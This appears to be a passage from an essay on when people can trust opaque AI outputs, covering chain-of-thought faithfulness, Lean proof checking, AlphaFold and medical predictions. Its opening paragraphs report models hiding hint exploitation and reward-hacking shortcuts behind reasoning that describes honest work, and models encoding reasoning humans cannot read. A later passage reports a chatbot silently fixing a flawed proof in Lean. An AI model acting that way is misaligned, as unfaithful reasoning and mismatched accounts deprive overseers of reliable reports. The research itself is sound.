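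If developers rewarded reasoning that graders found careful or convincing, the text would likewise become more convincing whether or not the answer depended on it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But the reasoning can still mislead when developers neither reward nor penalise what it says. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a penalty meant only to keep a model close to its earlier version led the model to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

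### When the model needs the text

Some researchers, including Scott Emmons and colleagues in 2025, have argued that written reasoning is much more trustworthy when a task is too hard to do without it. In an ordinary language model, each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. A longer calculation has to continue over several runs, and the written tokens carry results from one run to the next. If the model needs an intermediate result from the text, changing that result should change the answer.

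Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the answers of three small models depended on their written working. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its working, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, a wrong number in the working for a simple word problem led to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time. In harder arithmetic with many steps, it did so 64.5 per cent of the time. A Llama model showed a similar increase, from about 12 to 78 per cent. The third model, which had additional training in reasoning, carried far fewer of the errors through to its answers.

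This gives limited support to Emmons and colleagues' view. The answers to the hard problems often depended on the written steps, while the answers to the easy ones mostly did not. But Jia and Mu stress that they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the calculations inside the network. The answer might depend on the text even when a hint influences which steps the model writes. The words also don't have to carry information through their ordinary meaning. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2023 that language models can encode reasoning in text in ways that human readers cannot interpret.

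Harder problems don't always make the written reasoning more informative, either. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaced a model's internal activity at a written step with activity from a different version of the problem, and checked whether the answer changed to match that version. The written steps affected the answer more consistently in the stronger of the two models. In the weaker model, they stopped affecting it as the tasks got harder. The text is probably most informative on problems that a model can solve with written working but not without it. Jia and Mu's results fit this, since they used only problems that the models had solved.

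Even then, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each step by stopping a model after it, letting the model finish 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, first in the problem's set-up and later in the coordinates of a point. The first remark made no difference, but the second raised the chance of the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

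Harder problems were more likely to have at least one step that made a substantial difference, as Emmons and colleagues would expect. But such steps were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of all steps in one set of solutions. Du and colleagues trained other language models to find these steps from the text alone. The models did fairly well when the final answer was wrong, but achieved only 10 to 20 per cent of the realistically possible score when it was right.

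A step that makes no difference on this measure may still be necessary. If the model would work out the same subtotal on every attempt, writing it down doesn't change the odds of the final answer, even though the answer depends on the subtotal. Other steps may be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that whatever a model writes after it has committed to an answer has little effect on that answer. A hint can apparently make the model commit earlier. When Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, 58 per cent of its texts contained a step that made a substantial difference. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15 per cent did.

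### What a reader may infer

A reader who can check every premise and see that the conclusion follows can reasonably believe the conclusion, however the model reached it. Once she has checked the schoolbook proof that 36 plus 59 is 95, she no longer needs the model's answer, but she can't learn from the proof how the model will do on other sums or what mistakes to expect. Someone who believed the model's report that it used the schoolbook method might look out for forgotten carries. The method the researchers traced seems more likely to fail through a poor estimate, which could give 85 or 105.

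Most medical arguments are not proofs, and their strength depends on what they leave out. Suppose a patient has six independent findings. Three favour pneumonia with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and three count against it with a ratio of one half each. If the odds start even, they are still even after the doctor considers all six. But if she reads a text that mentions only the three favourable findings, she will arrive at odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89, even if every sentence in the text is true.

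A model that worked backwards from the diagnosis in a referral letter might well write such a text, so the argument's origin matters even to a reader who uses it only as an argument. The doctor can protect herself by comparing the text with the full record, or by running the model again without the letter. If the model argues equally well for heart failure when the letter suggests heart failure, its ability to argue for pneumonia is not evidence of pneumonia. The findings the text mentions are still evidence, but she should weigh them together with those it left out.

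Fluency is a poor guide to whether an argument is right, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate its style without getting the substance right. When a doctor finds a mistake in a model's argument for a diagnosis, she should stop counting the argument in the diagnosis's favour, though the diagnosis may still be correct. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma nearly always recovered from a planted wrong number in an easy problem, but usually didn't in the hard arithmetic. These results suggest that a mistake matters more on a hard question, though mistakes that a model makes by itself may have different effects from planted ones. On an easy question, the doctor can often judge the answer by how reliable the model has been on similar questions.

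If she can't judge the argument herself, she might ask the model to look for mistakes in a new conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tried this on illogical steps that models had passed over without comment in their solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed one, but it also reported one in 40 of the other 56. A warning from this model was only about 1.4 times as likely when there was a confirmed mistake as when there wasn't. A report of no mistake would have been stronger evidence, though 13 cases are too few to say how much stronger.

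## When can an output be checked without understanding the system?

People can check some outputs without understanding the system, and such a check is much better than a language model's review of its own solutions, which gives only weak warnings of error. If a system returns 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right. It then no longer matters how the system found the factors or how often it has been wrong before.

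### Outputs that only guide a search

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how people arrive at a claim, from the context of justification, which is their reasons for accepting it. Duede argues that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat an output as a finding, because a finding needs justification and nobody can evaluate the network's grounds for it. If the output only suggests where to look, scientists can justify what they find there by other means.

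Duede's first case comes from mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe knots with quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some of these quantities are geometric and others algebraic. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the two kinds were connected, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how much each input affected the network's error. The mathematicians combined the three inputs with the most effect into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.

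That conjecture was false, as they discovered by constructing knots that violated it. They revised it and proved that for every knot K of a large class (the hyperbolic knots),

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^(−3)

Here σ is the signature, vol and inj are two geometric measures of the space around the knot, and c is a constant. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature.

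The network was wrong about more than a fifth of the knots, but the theorem has no exceptions. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof would be just as valid if the network had been right only 40 per cent of the time, although the mathematicians might then not have looked for it. They found the three important inputs by interpreting the network, but Duede argues that they could have found them more slowly by trying different combinations, and that the proof doesn't depend on this step either. If the method had picked the wrong inputs, the mathematicians would have wasted time but not proved anything false.

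The second case is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. They compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant, and none was an input to the network. Duede holds that the improved theory based on these quantities is justified on its own merits, because it fits physical principles and predicts aftershocks better than the old one.

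This case is less convincing, because a theory of earthquakes can't be proved like a theorem. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two fitted numbers predicted aftershocks about as well as the network. The network's accuracy was therefore weaker evidence of new physics than it had seemed. But they showed this from earthquake data without knowing how the network worked, which supports Duede's view that the network's opacity doesn't prevent people from assessing the theory.

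### A machine-checked proof

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

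Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm. Its main factor is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn.

Nobody could have established this result by running the algorithm on examples. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), and no computer could store a larger input. Belief in the result therefore has to rest on a proof rather than a track record.

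OpenAI released a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. The checker confirms that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by a permitted rule. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a careless or deceptive author would only have more proofs rejected. The proof can therefore be checked without understanding how OpenAI's system produced it.

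Within days, people also had proofs they could read. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions written for simplicity rather than the best possible running time. In November, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which gives an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. Someone who follows one of these proofs has first-order evidence and doesn't have to rely on Lean or OpenAI.

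### The elliptic-curve seeds

Another discovery from the same month needed no proof. A widely used American standard for digital signatures relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and each of the disputed curves comes from a number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen curves it could break. The best available explanation was that an employee had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Anthropic's model Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

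Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to check this. The program starts the generator at a given second, takes the output 20 bytes at a time, and rejects each candidate that doesn't produce a valid curve. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, candidate 1,842 is the published seed of the curve P-256.

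The match is too unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 2^160 possible 20-byte seeds, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for every second would test about 6 × 10^11 seeds. If the published seed had come from a joke, the chance that one of these candidates would match it would be about 1 in 2 × 10^36. The same recipe also produces the seeds of the other curves. Anyone who runs the program can therefore be sure of the answer without knowing why Claude thought of this generator or how often Claude's guesses are right.

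The match doesn't by itself show that the agency was honest, since it could have tried many starting times and kept a curve it liked. Valsorda calculates that choosing the starting time would have given the agency barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion choices. That is far too few for the technique critics had described, which assumed 70 bits. The recipe also produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard includes, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing.

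### Can a computer provide a priori knowledge?

A priori knowledge is knowledge that can be justified without observation, such as a theorem one has proved. Philosophers have argued since 1979 about whether a computer can provide it. Thomas Tymoczko thought that belief in the four-colour theorem depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. That premise is empirical, like a claim about laboratory equipment, so he concluded that knowledge of the theorem was empirical too.

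Duede and Davey side instead with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember that she proved a lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof) that morning. She relies on her memory, but its reliability is not a premise of her proof. If it were, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories. Burge held that people are entitled to trust such resources for reasoning unless they have grounds for doubt. The computer that checked the 1,834 cases of the four-colour theorem is also such a resource, because it carried out its programmers' own reasoning. They needed to test it only to make sure that it did so.

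A network that only reports that all 1,834 cases are fine gives mathematicians no reasoning they can adopt. If it has never made a mistake, they have strong inductive grounds to believe it, as they would with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. Duede and Davey don't think this amounts to mathematical knowledge. The network's record also comes from other graphs, which may differ from these 1,834 in some way that matters, whereas the older program checked these cases directly.

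People can still gain a priori knowledge with a network's help if it returns something they can check. In one project, a language model wrote programs to construct "cap sets", collections of points in a certain kind of space with no three on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. One of the programs found a set of 512, which mathematicians then verified. Duede and Davey make the more surprising claim that people can gain such knowledge even when a proof is too long for anyone to read. If a transparent program checks the proof as a person would, one inference at a time, people can rely on that program as they relied on the one used to prove the four-colour theorem. Their knowledge then comes from the checker, so the system that wrote the proof can be opaque.

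The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is more sceptical. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not know them until he has studied them himself. His description probably fits most people who hear that Lean has accepted a proof. But transparency depends on the person. Someone who understands how the checker works and runs it herself is in much the same position as the people who wrote the four-colour program. The rest of us have testimony about the check, which can still justify being almost certain.

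### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker does not check whether a formal statement expresses what its users meant to prove. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that it establishes only the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people coding a theorem incorrectly. For example, if the formal definition of running time left out the time spent looking up answers in an enormous table, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be easy to find, and Lean would accept a proof that it was fast.

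Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended theorem, with a slightly longer running time that still refutes the hypothesis. Reading a statement takes much less work than reading its proof, and Szeider did not assess the proof. A reader also has to check for unproved assumptions, such as those introduced by Lean's "sorry" command, which lets a step through without proof.

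A formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. When they asked the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would be accepting an incorrect argument.

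Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One bound in the paper uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But a person still has to check each step in the paper that has no exact counterpart in Lean.

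Checking a proof does not guarantee that anyone understands it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult manuscript as a student, then having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, regard this kind of gap as a serious problem. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it, and that OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in one day used up attention this process needs.

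Their worry about attention is reasonable, especially for the manuscripts that came without a Lean proof, but their view seems too strict as an account of when belief is justified. Two days after OpenAI announced its refutation, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof. He had good grounds for this, even with most of the work of understanding the proof still to be done.

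### AlphaFold

Many scientific outputs are testable in principle, but people often use them without testing them. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers can test a prediction by crystallising the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays, but this can take months or years. A public database holds more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions, roughly a thousand times the number of structures scientists have determined by experiment.

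Each prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. These scores help users decide which parts to trust, but the same network produces them, so they need testing too.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues published such a test in 2023. They compared predictions with 102 maps of electron density, which show where the atoms are in a crystal. They had computed these maps without relying on an earlier model of the protein. Many predictions matched closely, but the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the structures that scientists had worked out from the experiments. Some parts with very high confidence scores were wrong. Terwilliger's group has estimated that amino acids with scores above 90 have a typical error of about 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, but that about one in ten is off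 by more than 2 ångströms. They recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

How accurate a prediction must be depends on its use. Masha Karelina, Joseph Noh and Ron Dror found in 2023 that AlphaFold 2's models of the pockets where drugs bind were more accurate than those from older methods. But when they used these models to predict how a drug would sit in the pocket, the results were no better than with the older models and much worse than with experimental structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, so it needs its own tests.

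Philosophers disagree about the standing of these predictions. Duede cites an earlier version of AlphaFold as an example of outputs that scientists treat as findings, and he thinks opacity causes trouble when outputs are used this way. *Of opaque oracles* requires only tested reliability. Both views seem right about some uses. Crystallographers often start from a predicted structure when they interpret their X-ray data, and the data then show where the prediction was wrong, so the prediction only guides a search. A biologist who takes a structure from the database and designs a drug around it, without any experiment, is relying on AlphaFold's record for similar proteins. Testing the drug in cells would check the drug, but success would not show that every detail of the structure was right.

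### Diagnoses, forecasts and risk scores

A doctor has no equivalent of a proof checker for a positive pneumonia output. She could order another test, using the output partly as a guide, but medical tests can be wrong, so the output still matters as evidence after the test. Suppose, as before, that the prior probability is one in ten and the output has a likelihood ratio of 9, and that an independent blood test has a ratio of 10. If both are positive, the probability of pneumonia is 0.91, compared with 0.53 for a positive blood test alone. Much of the doctor's confidence therefore still comes from the output, and she still needs to know how reliable the system is.

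A guide can also do harm by missing something. If the X-ray system returns a negative output for a patient with pneumonia, the doctor may not order the test that would have revealed the mistake. Mathematicians, however, would have been no worse off than before if the network had overlooked the connection between the two kinds of quantities.

Some checks come too late to help with the decision. A forecast can be compared with tomorrow's weather, but the city has to decide today whether to issue a heat warning. A single day also can't show whether a 70 per cent chance of rain was the right figure, since both a wet day and a dry one are compatible with it. For some risk scores, the decision prevents the check, as it also can in hiring. If a judge keeps a man in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended had he been released.
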